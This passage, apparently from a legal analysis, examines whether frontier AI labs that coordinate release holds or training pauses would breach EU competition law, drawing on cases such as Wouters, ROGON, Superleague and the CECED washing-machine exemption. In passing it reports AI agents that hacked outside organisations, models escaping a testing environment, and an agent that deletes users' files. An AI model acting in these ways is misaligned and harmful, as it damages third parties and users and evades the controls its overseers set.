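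A pause in training is further removed from customers than a delayed release, since they cannot yet know what the next model would have been like. That would make the pause's effects harder to prove, but it could still fall under Article 101(1)(b), which covers technical development as well as sales. The carmakers were also coordinating on future models.

Delaying releases and pausing training affect competition between labs differently. Suppose one lab will have a model ready on 1 April and another on 1 June. If they agree that neither will launch before 1 June, the leading lab loses its two-month advantage. If instead they both pause training for six weeks, and this delays both models equally, the leader is still two months ahead. A leading lab may therefore find a pause easier to accept. A smaller competitor that joined the pause would lose six weeks in which it might have caught up.

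### The market and the rivals outside it

If a joint delay is not a restriction by object, an authority has to examine its effects, starting with the market where the labs compete. A market consists of the products that customers consider reasonable substitutes. Someone who wants help with a letter can use many AI models, including older ones, but a company that needs an agent to work unsupervised on its software for a day has far fewer choices. Two labs could therefore have a modest share of a market for all AI models and nearly all of a market limited to models that can do this kind of long, unsupervised work.

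The European Commission considers that an agreement between competitors does not appreciably restrict competition if their combined market share is 10% or less on every market it affects. This might protect two start-ups, but the leading labs can hardly rely on it. The threshold does not apply to restrictions by object, which Article 101(1) covers whatever the companies' market shares. Exceeding 10% does not create a presumption against the companies, and the authority still has to examine their market power.

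Market power includes the ability to profitably keep output, quality or innovation below the competitive level for a time. Two labs that withhold their models have little of this power if customers can immediately get something as good elsewhere. The most likely alternatives are models from Chinese developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An arrangement between two American labs would not bind the developers of either. If one of these developers released a comparable model within two weeks, the joint delay would probably have very little effect on competition, but if they needed six months to catch up, most customers would have to wait.

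Even then, some customers could not switch. A company may have built its software around one lab's model, and a hospital's security rules may exclude Chinese providers. An authority would look at how many customers were in this position and might treat them as a separate market.

The beef processors also argued that up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland, that four large retailers had strong bargaining power, and that new companies could enter the market. These arguments failed because the Court did not need to examine effects. Labs could use such arguments if their delay were not found to be a restriction by object.

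But this defence can weaken the labs' safety justification for the delay. The more easily an outsider can supply the same capability, the less the delay harms competition, and the less it protects the public from that capability. A delay can still improve safety with little harm to competition when the problem is specific to one model. If a lab's agent tends to delete its users' files, repairing it protects those users even if a competitor releases a better agent in the meantime.

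### What would have happened anyway

The labs' strongest argument may be the counterfactual. If both would have held their models for a month without coordinating, the coordination did not delay either release. The best evidence would again be test results and board papers from before the contact.

In the game described earlier, if the customers are worth 3, the second lab would have made the same choice as the first even without coordination, so the authority would have to show that the first lab would have launched. If the customers are worth 6, both labs would have launched without coordination, so the coordination caused the whole delay. An arrangement between labs therefore restricts competition most when it is most needed for safety.

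The labs could also argue that they had no competition to restrict, because neither could have delayed its model's release alone. The European Commission accepts that cooperation generally has no restrictive effects if the companies could not have carried out the project independently, for instance because of limited technical capabilities. This does not apply if less restrictive terms would have been enough. "Pacing the Frontier", signed by lab employees, makes a claim similar to the labs' argument.

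This probably stretches the principle too far. The principle concerns companies that lack the means to do something, and a lab always has the means to postpone a launch. The lab may lose a great deal of money, but that is a normal risk of competition. OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026, and no other lab is known to have paused with it.

A better version of the argument starts from a joint project. Under the rule on "ancillary restraints", a restriction falls outside Article 101(1) if it is proportionate and objectively necessary for cooperation that does not itself restrict competition. Suppose three labs help software makers repair a set of flaws that their new models can exploit, and agree not to release those models until the repairs are ready. An early release would defeat the project by letting attackers use the flaws before they were repaired. The labs would have to show that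 the project would be impossible without the delay, not just harder or less profitable. They would also have to end the delay when the repairs were ready.

### A delay of a few weeks

That a delay lasts only two or three weeks is a weak defence if the delay is a restriction by object. The beef processors' non-compete clause and limits on land use were temporary, but the Court held that this did not change the nature of the plan. The carmakers infringed Article 101 without delaying or changing any car in the way they had discussed.

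In an analysis of effects, however, the length of a delay matters a good deal, because the harm must be appreciable. Three weeks would be trivial for a product that stays on the market for ten years, but AI models last a much shorter time. If a lab releases a new model every 16 weeks, a four-week delay takes up a quarter of that period.

Repeated holds could make this worse if each one also postpones the start of work on the next model. After five models, each held for four weeks, customers would be 20 weeks further behind than they would have been without the holds, which is more than a whole generation. If the labs continue working on the next model during each hold, customers will stay only about four weeks behind.

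An authority would struggle to prove that a single short delay had an appreciable effect on competition. The older models stay on sale, some customers switch to another supplier, and most of the rest receive the new model before they have planned anything around it. The authority would have a better case if the labs had agreed to wait again the next time.

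## Whether safety can justify the restriction

Suppose an authority proves that two labs coordinated a six-week release hold and that the hold restricted competition. The labs can still argue that the hold served the public interest and therefore falls outside Article 101(1), or they can claim the exemption in Article 101(3).

### The public-interest exception

The public-interest argument goes back to *Wouters* (C-309/99), a 2002 judgment about a Dutch Bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the rule limited competition but held that it did not infringe Article 101(1), because the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the profession. In *Meca-Medina* (C-519/04 P, 2006), the Court applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules after two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspension.

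The test now appears in the CJEU's *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026). (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.) The German football federation, the DFB, had made rules for clubs and players who hire agents. Agents had to register, for example, and could not earn commission on the transfer of a minor. The Court held that such rules can escape Article 101(1) if they meet these conditions:

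- Legitimate aim. They pursue an objective in the public interest that is not in itself anti-competitive.
- Suitability. They are an appropriate way to achieve it.
- Necessity. No less restrictive measure would work as well.
- Proportionality. Their effect on competition is not excessive compared with the public interest, and in particular they do not eliminate all competition.

A restriction by object cannot benefit from this exception, even if it would meet all the conditions. The CJEU took that position in *European Superleague Company* (2023), a case about FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies. Their rules required anyone starting a new competition between clubs to get their approval first. According to the article *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that the rules restricted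 competition only by effect and that sporting aims could justify them. The Court found a restriction by object, which made that justification unavailable.

Whether the labs can use this defence therefore depends largely on how their delay is classified. A common launch date is probably a restriction by object, so the exception would not cover it even if the delay prevented an epidemic. A shared minimum level of safeguards is much more likely to qualify.

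It is also debatable whether private companies with no regulatory mandate can use the exception. The German court that referred *ROGON* pointed out that the exception had so far helped only professional bodies with legal powers and sports organisations governing their own affairs. Hua and Belfield noted in 2021 that the rule in *Wouters* had a public-law character that cooperation between AI companies lacks.

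*ROGON* has since weakened this objection. The DFB had no authorisation from the German legislature, but the CJEU held that the exception could still apply. A body that exercises real state powers does not need the exception, because it is not acting as an association of undertakings. The Court also worded the test to include agreements and concerted practices between companies, as well as association rules.

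On that wording, two labs could try to rely on the exception, although a court might well hesitate to accept this. In the decided cases, a body made general rules for a whole profession or sport. Two companies choosing when to sell their own products look much less like a regulator. An industry body that published its rules and let every developer help write them would have a stronger argument.

The CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026) is the closest case to an emergency measure by competitors. In April 2020, with the season suspended because of COVID-19 and ten rounds left, Portugal's first-division football clubs agreed in a videoconference not to hire any player who had ended his contract with another club because of the pandemic. The Court called this a manifest restriction of competition for players, but said that the context can show that such conduct is not harmful enough to be a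 restriction by object. In *The CJEU Next Wave on Sports and Competition*, the law firm Latham & Watkins takes this context to include the pandemic and the structure of professional sport.

If the context means that a measure is not a restriction by object, the public-interest exception becomes available again. Labs facing a sudden hazard could therefore cite the case of the Portuguese clubs. But a lab can sell a model without its rivals, unlike football clubs, which need one another to finish a season.

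This analysis assumes a court treats the six-week hold as a restriction by effect. Stopping a model from helping people make biological weapons is clearly a legitimate aim. Whether the hold is suitable depends on what happens during the six weeks. If the labs repair their safeguards, or software makers fix the flaws the models can exploit, the wait reduces the danger. If a third developer already sells a comparable model, the wait may achieve very little.

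The labs would find it harder to show that the restriction was necessary. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview rather than withholding it entirely, and an authority would ask why each lab could not do the same on its own. If the labs coordinated informally and never wrote down which models they would hold back, for how long and why, they would struggle even more to prove that they went no further than necessary.

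Part of the labs' arrangement might also be lawful even if the rest is not. In *ROGON* the Court said that a judge should normally look separately at each set of provisions that has its own objective or effect. A judge could therefore uphold each lab's promise to wait until its own model passes a test, even after rejecting a promise to launch on the same day.

### The washing machines that the Commission exempted

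The Article 101(3) exemption is open to restrictions by object too, although Hua and Belfield warn that companies rarely have a good argument for it in such cases. The makers of Europe's washing machines did. The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the Spanish text of the decision, concerns an agreement within CECED, the association of European household appliance makers. (The title says 1999, but the EESC (2004), an EU advisory body, dates the decision to January 2000.)

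In September 1997, manufacturers with about 90% of the market agreed to stop making or importing the least efficient washing machines. EU labels graded the machines from A to G. The manufacturers would drop most machines in categories E, F and G by the end of 1997, and most in category D two years later. This would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995, but these categories made up only 10% to 11% of the machines sold in 1997.

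The Commission found a restriction by object. The agreement assured the makers of efficient machines that nobody else in it would sell cheaper, less efficient ones, and it left customers with less choice. The Commission then went through the conditions for exemption:

- Benefit. CECED expected washing machines to use 7.5 terawatt-hours less electricity in 2015, compared with total use of 38 in 1995. Without an agreement, a 20% gain in efficiency would have taken eight years instead of four.
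- Fair share for consumers. Lower electricity bills would repay the higher purchase price in 9 to 40 months, and the average machine lasted 12 years.
- Indispensability. The Commission considered an average target for the industry, information campaigns and an eco-label. It thought that large retailers could undermine the target by ordering inefficient machines. Information would not be enough because buyers do not take the cost of pollution into account. The eco-label rewarded the best machines but did not remove the worst.
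- Remaining competition. Manufacturers still competed on price, brand and technical features, and all of them had access to the technology for efficient machines.

The Commission also estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It said that these environmental benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing. Labs would want to quote that passage, because the people a release hold protects may not be their customers. European Sources Online reports that the Commission's competition department later closed similar cases about dishwashers and water heaters after concluding that the benefits outweighed the restrictions.

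Labs that start delaying models while they negotiate a common standard may need an exemption before they conclude any agreement. In the CECED decision, the washing-machine makers felt bound from 1996 by the spirit of the agreement they were still discussing, and several cut or ended production of inefficient models. The Commission classed this as an agreement or at least a concerted practice. Its exemption did not cover this conduct because it ran only from October 1997, when CECED notified the agreement. Labs no longer have to notify an agreement to qualify for an exemption.

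The European Commission kept the washing machines as an example in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, with invented figures. In the example, producers with almost the whole market agree to phase out models that make up 35% of sales. The average buyer of these models then has to pay at least €40 to €70 more for a machine, but recovers this in one to two years. The Commission considers the agreement likely to qualify for exemption.

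The reasoning has narrowed since 2000, however, and benefits to society now count only to the extent that they reach customers in the market concerned. Those customers must gain at least as much as they lose. The original agreement would probably still pass. If society's benefits were seven times the extra cost, buyers needed to receive only about a seventh of them to break even, and at least 77% of households in every member state had a washing machine.

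### A six-week hold under the four conditions

The washing-machine makers withdrew their worst products and kept selling their best. Labs that delay their newest models are holding back their best products, so they need a different explanation of the benefit.

Labs that delay releases together must show a benefit beyond the delay itself. The Commission requires efficiencies to be objective, concrete and verifiable, with an estimate of their size. A lab could meet this standard by showing that its model helped testers complete a cyberattack in 30 of 100 attempts before a repair and in two afterwards, but not by claiming that slower progress is generally safer. Hua and Belfield add that companies are most likely to produce efficiencies by combining complementary skills. Two labs might do this if they used the delay to work on a shared safeguard, but not if they only waited at the same time.

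The Commission considers whether a restriction is indispensable before it considers whether consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, because companies cannot use those benefits to justify restrictions they did not need. The agreement as a whole, and each restriction in it, must be reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits, with no practicable and less restrictive alternative. For a release delay, this depends on whether each lab could have delayed on its own.

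In the two-lab game, if the customers are worth 3, both labs might hold without an agreement, so it is hard to call an agreement indispensable. If the customers are worth 6, neither lab would hold without some form of commitment. The Commission recognises a similar problem, the "first mover disadvantage", in which a company that invests in a sustainable product bears costs that its competitors avoid.

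To justify the restriction on safety grounds, the labs have to argue that neither would have delayed release without the coordination. This conflicts with their best argument about effects, which was that both would have delayed anyway. Lawyers can plead the two arguments in the alternative, but the same board papers will be evidence on each and can hardly support both.

The labs would also struggle to show that an agreement was indispensable, because no one has reported that Anthropic or OpenAI waited for an assurance from the other before restricting Mythos Preview or slowing Astra in 2026. They could reply that a company may be able to bear a two-week delay alone but not a six-week one. That would make the agreement indispensable only for the last four weeks, and the labs would need evidence of how quickly customers leave. They would also have to justify each term separately. A common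 end date would be the hardest term to defend if one lab had finished its repairs earlier.

The labs' position is strongest on remaining competition, because they would still compete on price and with the models already on sale. The Commission accepts that an agreement may cover an entire industry if the companies continue to compete vigorously on at least one important point. It also allows companies to eliminate competition for a limited period if this does not affect how competition develops afterwards. One six-week hold could meet that condition, but a series of them might not, and a hold that let a slower lab catch up with the leader would not.

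Wide participation may even help justify a release delay. In another of the Commission's examples, two out of ten washing-machine makers stop selling polluting models, and customers buy such models from the other eight. Similarly, if two labs wait while a third launches, customers can use the third lab's model. The delay is therefore more likely to produce its benefit if every developer with a comparable model takes part, although this also makes it more restrictive.

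### Harm to people who are not customers

The most difficult part of the exemption is the requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. "Consumers" here means the product's direct and indirect customers, including businesses that build on it. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients may not be customers of either kind.

The European Commission accepts three kinds of benefit. One is what customers gain from using the product, for instance because the repaired model no longer deletes their files. Another is the value customers place on the product's effect on other people, which companies can try to measure by asking what customers would pay for it. The Commission warns that people's survey answers can differ from what they buy, and that companies should not project their own preferences onto consumers. The second warning seems relevant to labs whose staff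 worry about AI much more than most subscribers do.

Finally, "collective benefits" reach a wider part of society whether or not customers care about them. These count if the customers substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or are part of that group, and if the customers' own share is large enough. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so the cleaner air counts. People who buy sustainable cotton usually live far from the fields, so cleaner water there counts only if they are willing to pay for it. By the same reasoning, preventing an attack in Brazil would not count towards a European subscriber's share of the benefit.

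An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a cyberattack would cost the EU's 450 million residents €100 each, or €45 billion in total, and a six-week hold cuts the probability of the attack from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit is €1 per resident, or €450 million in total. Ten million people subscribe to the labs' models, and waiting costs them €3 each, or €30 million in total.

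Society gains 15 times what the subscribers lose, but the subscribers' own share of that gain is only €10 million, against a loss of €30 million. Unless they gain in some other way, the hold fails the condition. Adding subscribers would not change this, because their gain and their loss would grow in proportion. When everyone bears the danger equally, the test is whether an average customer gains more in safety than they lose by waiting.

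If the attack would instead cost €1,000 per resident, each subscriber gains €10 from the hold and loses €3, so the hold meets the fair-share condition. Because a catastrophe could also harm customers, the condition is easier to meet for catastrophic risks than for moderate ones, especially moderate risks whose victims are mostly non-customers.

The safety argument is weakest on the probability of an attack. In the first version of the example, the hold would have to reduce the risk by three percentage points for customers to break even, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely. If figures are unavailable, the Commission will consider other evidence of a clear and more than marginal benefit to customers, giving particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. An outside test of the model would therefore help the labs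 more than their own estimate.

It is odd that a hospital's patients count for so little. The usual defence of the rule is that competition authorities protect customers, and that legislators, who answer to everyone, should decide when customers must give something up for others. This division of work is reasonable when legislators have time to act, but a lab that finds a hazard a week before launch may not be able to wait for them.

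### Is AI safety a form of sustainability?

The approach to collective benefits comes from the chapter on sustainability agreements in the Horizontal Guidelines. The Commission broadly defines sustainable development as society using today's resources without compromising future generations' ability to meet their own needs. Its non-exhaustive list of examples goes well beyond the environment and includes human rights, animal welfare and "resilient infrastructure and innovation".

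AI safety could fit some of this wording. Preventing models from attacking power grids clearly relates to resilient infrastructure. Public health could also cover it, since in another of the chapter's examples food manufacturers agree on recommended fat levels. An agreement to prevent human extinction would protect future generations. But the chapter does not mention AI, and a court might well think that the Commission was writing about resources and working conditions, not dangerous technology.

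If companies show that an agreement's main object is a sustainability objective, and this creates reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by its nature, an authority must examine its effects. The public-interest exception might then become available too. A system for monitoring compliance counts as evidence that the objective is genuine, so the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would help the labs show this.

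Sustainability standards also have a "soft safe harbour", a set of conditions under which the Commission thinks that a standard is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects. Constantin describes it as the only one that the EU has written for competitors' standards since 2004, although the four conditions for ordinary standards work in much the same way. The conditions for sustainability standards are:

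1. The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
2. Companies that do not want to join have no obligation to comply.
3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard, but each remains free to go further.
4. They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Outsiders have effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, and can adopt the standard later.
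6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

The third condition is valuable for AI safety because it lets a sustainability standard bind its participants and stay within its safe harbour, which an ordinary standard cannot do.

The sixth condition may be a problem because the leading labs would probably together hold more than 20% of the market. They would then have to show that their safeguards do not make the product significantly worse or more expensive. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a dangerous virus also tends to block some questions from students and vaccine researchers. If this happens often, customers could reasonably call it a loss of quality.

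A joint release hold would not qualify for the safe harbour, because the Commission excludes agreements that limit participants' output of the products concerned. This exclusion is in tension with the Commission's statement that competitors may want to agree to phase out unsustainable products. Perhaps the difference is that customers of a discontinued product can buy a replacement, while customers during a release hold have only the older model. The labs would need an individual assessment, but falling outside the safe harbour would not create a presumption against them.

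Participants in a standard may invite other developers to adopt it, but if they agree to put direct pressure on competitors to stop selling models that do not meet it, the Commission treats the agreement as a restriction by object.

### Cooperation or competition

Hua and Belfield concluded that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious competition concerns. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation, from exchanging information and setting standards to two more ambitious proposals. Under a "Windfall Clause", a company promises in advance to redistribute profits above a very high level. Under the "Assist Clause" in OpenAI's charter, a lab would stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to building human-level AI and start helping it. For each form, they looked for changes that would take it outside Article 101(1) or help it qualify for exemption.

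This is convincing for much of the labs' work on standards and research, but less so for a release hold. Hua and Belfield themselves list output limits and payments to a competitor to delay a launch among the restrictions by object. Their study predates *Superleague*, which ruled out public-interest justifications for such restrictions. They did not try to decide whether competition law is good or bad for AI governance overall.

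The opposing view is that competition itself makes AI safer. The European Commission starts from the principle that each company should decide for itself how to be sustainable. If customers value the result, companies will gain business from good decisions and lose it from bad ones. Hua and Belfield provide some support for this view. They call responsible development an essential part of competition between AI companies and cite the damage done by the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Competition also leads labs to try different safeguards. If they all adopt the same flawed safeguard, every model will have that flaw.

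This argument works for harms that customers notice, since a business will leave a lab whose agent deletes its files. The business has much less reason to leave a lab whose model gives a stranger useful advice about pathogens, and the Commission accepts that markets often fail to deal with harm to third parties. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest when the victims are not customers, but the fair-share condition is also hardest to meet in those cases.

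Labs could also use safety to hide ordinary collusion. The Commission says that companies cannot escape Article 101 simply by citing a sustainability objective, and it treats standards that disguise limits on output or innovation as restrictions by object. An authority would be right to suspect collusion if two labs held back a harmless product along with the dangerous one, did no safety work during the delay, or raised the price of their older models.

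The labs' motives will probably be mixed, since a lab may sincerely fear a hazard and also be glad that its rival is waiting. Mixed motives need not defeat the defence. In its CECED decision, the Commission noted that the makers of efficient washing machines gained protection from cheaper products in a stagnant market, but it still exempted their agreement because it met the conditions.

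## Legal duties, official encouragement and requests for clearance

A lab might argue that the law required it to wait, rather than that a joint delay did more good than harm. Article 101 covers only what companies do on their own initiative, so it does not cover a delay that the state ordered, but it does cover one that a politician merely praised.

### When the law leaves no choice

The leading case, *Ladbroke* (C-359/95 P, 1997), began when a British bookmaker complained to the Commission about the French racecourse companies, which ran their off-course betting through a single body with exclusive rights under French law. The Court of Justice held that Article 101 does not apply if national legislation requires the anti-competitive conduct or creates a legal framework that eliminates any possibility of competing. If the law leaves companies some room to restrict competition by their own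 choice, Article 101 applies to that conduct.

The Court dealt with weaker forms of state involvement in *CIF* (C-198/01, 2003). A 1923 decree had set up a consortium of Italian match makers, which divided production among its members. The Court held that a competition authority must disapply a national law that requires companies to break Article 101. The authority may not punish companies for what the law required of them before the decision to disapply it became final. If the law only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority may punish past conduct too, but it must take the legal background into account.

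A member state therefore could not give the labs lasting protection by ordering them to pause together. An EU regulation is different, because the duty to disapply in *CIF* concerned national law. The reasoning in *Ladbroke* should still cover a lab that does only what the regulation requires.

Official approval does not by itself exempt conduct from competition law either. Germany's telecoms regulator had examined Deutsche Telekom's charges, but in 2010 the Court upheld a finding that they broke Article 102, because the company could have adjusted some of them itself. Similarly, under paragraph 372 of the Horizontal Guidelines, Article 101 still applies when a public authority encourages competitors to exchange information. A lab that shares data with a rival because of a regulation should share only what the regulation requires.

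### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require

The EU's AI Act is the law most likely to compel a lab to hold back a release. Since August 2025 it has imposed special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to Constantin's summary of Article 55, the developer must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. None of these duties specifies a capability at which a lab must hold a model back.

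The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. A lab that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A lab that signs makes three promises that affect releases:

- Risk tiers. The lab defines measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its model must not yet have reached at least one tier for each risk.
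- An acceptance decision. The lab explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin.
- Not proceeding. If the risk is unacceptable, the lab must deal with it before going further. It may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess the risk again.

Each lab chooses where to set its tiers, how wide to make the margin and which safeguards to use. It also decides how long a hold lasts, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

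Suppose a lab has promised not to release a model that can attack a power grid unaided, and tests show that its new model can. The Code may now require the lab to wait, but the lab itself wrote the tier that led to this result. If it wrote the tier alone, there was no coordination and it hardly needs the *Ladbroke* defence. If it agreed the tier with a rival, the defence would probably fail, because the Code did not require the two labs to choose the same tier. The Code also gives two labs no reason to end their holds on the same day.

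An order to a specific lab would be much better protection. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make binding the safeguards that a developer offers in talks with the AI Office. A lab under such an order could argue that the law compelled its delay. A rival that delayed a similar model without an order could not argue this, but it could still say that it had adapted to public news. If the two labs had agreed beforehand what to offer the AI Office, a later order would not excuse that agreement.

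No such order is publicly known. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a package of simplifications that took effect in the summer, did not change the systemic-risk rules, according to Constantin. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

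If the AI Act does not reach a model that is still in testing, a lab cannot use the compulsion defence to claim that the Act forced it to pause training. Even if it does, the defence would be hard to reconcile with how the labs explained their holds and pauses in 2026, which was mostly by their own tests, incidents and standards. A lab that first mentioned the Act after an inspection would not be very convincing.

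### Matching thresholds under a common rule

The Code is more useful as an innocent explanation for similar thresholds. If an authority relies only on the similarity, a lab needs a plausible explanation other than coordination, but it does not have to show that the law dictated every word. Two labs that signed the same Code will cover the same four risks, define their tiers by capability and revise their frameworks at about the same time.

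Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before the Code existed, so the Code can explain only later revisions. The promises the labs made in Seoul better explain frameworks published soon afterwards.

The Code also explains why labs' thresholds share a general form better than it explains why their details match. Suppose two labs use the same test of hacking ability, and each treats a model as dangerous if it completes 40% of the tasks, a figure that is not in the Code. If each lab chose independently from five equally plausible round numbers, they would have a 1 in 5 chance of matching, so the match would be weak evidence of coordination. On the same assumptions, the chance of matching on all four risks would be (1/5)^4, or 1 in 625, and an authority would reasonably ask for an explanation.

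Copying the first lab's published figures would be a lawful explanation for the matching numbers, but the second lab could not rely on it if its drafts from before that publication already contained all four. The labs might still have taken the figures from the same outside research. In future they might also take them from a European technical standard, which would explain identical numbers much better than the Code does.

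### Von der Leyen's call for pacing

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's first essay, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing in her annual State of the Union speech. She promised to arrange a discussion with the major labs about how public authorities can support their efforts, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). She gave no date and named no companies. She also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

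Von der Leyen's speech would give a lab accused of joining a slowdown very little defence to liability. She supported slower development, but she did not order anyone to delay a model or tell competitors to agree to slow down. Under EU law, a company can rely on an official assurance only if the competent authority gave it in precise terms. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), the Court held that freight forwarders could not escape a fine on the ground that their lawyers and an Austrian court had thought their cartel lawful. A political speech that does not mention competition law is a weaker basis for a defence than legal advice or a court decision. The speech also came too late to explain the joint work that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September, which had begun weeks earlier.

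The speech has another weakness as evidence, because an authority could object that the labs had asked for the encouragement they were relying on. Von der Leyen based her case on what the labs' chief executives had said, and argued that if the developers were clear about the need to slow down, "then we should be too". In Soares and Jahangir (2026), *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complains that the speech copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

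Encouragement could still reduce a fine. The Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines include, as a mitigating circumstance, that public authorities authorised or encouraged the conduct. In 2001, after mad cow disease had cut demand for beef, French farmers' and slaughterers' federations agreed on minimum prices with the agriculture minister's strong support. The Commission fined them in 2003, but took the minister's intervention into account in setting the fines. His role was much more direct than von der Leyen's, because he had pressed the federations to reach a deal.

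The discussion that von der Leyen promised could create a new risk if several labs attend together, because an official's presence would not make it lawful for one lab to tell another its launch date. The labs could describe hazards in the joint session, and each could give the Commission its release plans separately.

Soares and Jahangir also quote Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks the EU still lacks "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. If EU law set red lines precise enough to determine when a lab must stop, labs that stopped there would then have a strong defence under *Ladbroke*.

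### The waiver that Amodei wants

Amodei asked Washington, not Brussels, to let the labs discuss safety, and the reaction was cool. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to talk. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, treat the request as a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Ferguson's suspicion may be fair to some of the companies, but the two requests are compatible, since a lab could want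 legislation and also want to talk to its rivals lawfully until the legislation arrives.

Even if the US government granted the waiver, it would not protect the labs in Europe. The Court of Justice rejected almost the same defence in 1988, in an earlier judgment about the wood pulp producers. The American producers' export association pointed out that a US statute, the Webb-Pomerene Act, exempted export cartels from American antitrust law. The Court saw no conflict between the two legal systems, because the statute allowed such cartels without requiring them. A waiver for AI safety talks would also permit the talks without requiring them, so the labs could comply with both systems by not using it. The waiver could even increase the labs' legal risk in Europe if they spoke more freely because their American lawyers had approved the discussion.

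### Whom the labs could ask in Brussels

Constantin argues that Europe cannot grant a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Until then, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask it to exempt the agreement, as the washing-machine makers did. The labs can still ask the Commission for reassurance, which it can give in several ways, although most give less protection than an exemption did.

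| Tool | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance letter, under a 2022 notice | A new or unresolved question about a real practice, current or planned | Nobody, although the Commission takes the letter into account if it examines the practice later |
| Finding of inapplicability, under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 | A practice that the Commission finds to be outside Article 101(1) or exempt under Article 101(3) | The Commission, national authorities and national courts |
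| Commitments, under Article 9 of the same regulation | Concerns that the Commission has raised in an investigation | The companies that offered them |
| Comfort letter of 2020 | Cooperation on hospital medicines during the pandemic | Nobody |

The guidance letter is the most realistic choice. The Commission issues one if existing law does not answer the question clearly and a public answer would be useful beyond the individual case. AI labs should be able to meet both conditions, because no court has ruled on joint safety measures by AI developers, the products are economically important, and the Commission's president has said she wants to support pacing.

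In July 2025 the Commission issued two such letters, one about port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together and the other about car companies that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. The letters show that the Commission will answer competitors who want to do something new together. But joint buying and licensing are easier to approve than an agreement to withhold a product from customers.

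The labs would have to describe a concrete plan, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. It also does not give guidance on practices that have ended, so a letter could not clear the August and September talks if they are over. The Commission keeps the information applicants send and can use it in a later investigation, so applying could be risky for a lab that has already discussed launch dates with a rival. A national court could disagree with the letter, but a lab that had followed it in good faith would have a strong argument against a Commission fine.

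A finding of inapplicability would come closest to the waiver that Amodei wants. It would be a formal decision that national authorities and courts could not contradict. Regulation 1/2003 reserves such findings for exceptional cases, particularly new types of practice that the case law has not settled, and a joint safety measure fits that description fairly well. However, only the Commission can start the procedure, and it does not appear to have done so since gaining the power in 2004. Before adopting a decision, it would have to publish the main points of the case and give others at least a month to comment. The comments would probably be hostile, given the objections from Mistral and others that Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) report in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*.

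Companies can offer commitments to end an investigation, as the container lines did, but they cannot use them to have a plan cleared in advance. A lab under investigation might promise to stop making its release delays conditional on a rival's, but customers could still sue it in national courts.

The comfort letter is the best precedent for a quick response from the Commission. In April 2020, when hospitals were short of medicines for intensive care patients, the Commission told the association Medicines for Europe that its members could coordinate production and stocks. The conditions were much like those in the Horizontal Guidelines' example of medical producers who share data during a shortage. In 2021 the Commission issued a second letter, for an event that brought together companies that could help produce vaccines. It withdrew its special pandemic framework in October 2022, when it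 adopted the new notice on guidance letters.

Labs that warn one another about a dangerous flaw could reasonably ask for the same treatment. A joint release hold is a harder case because it would reduce supply, whereas the medicine makers were cooperating to increase it. The medicine shortage was also visible in hospitals, while labs might have to persuade officials of a danger that had so far appeared only in their own tests.

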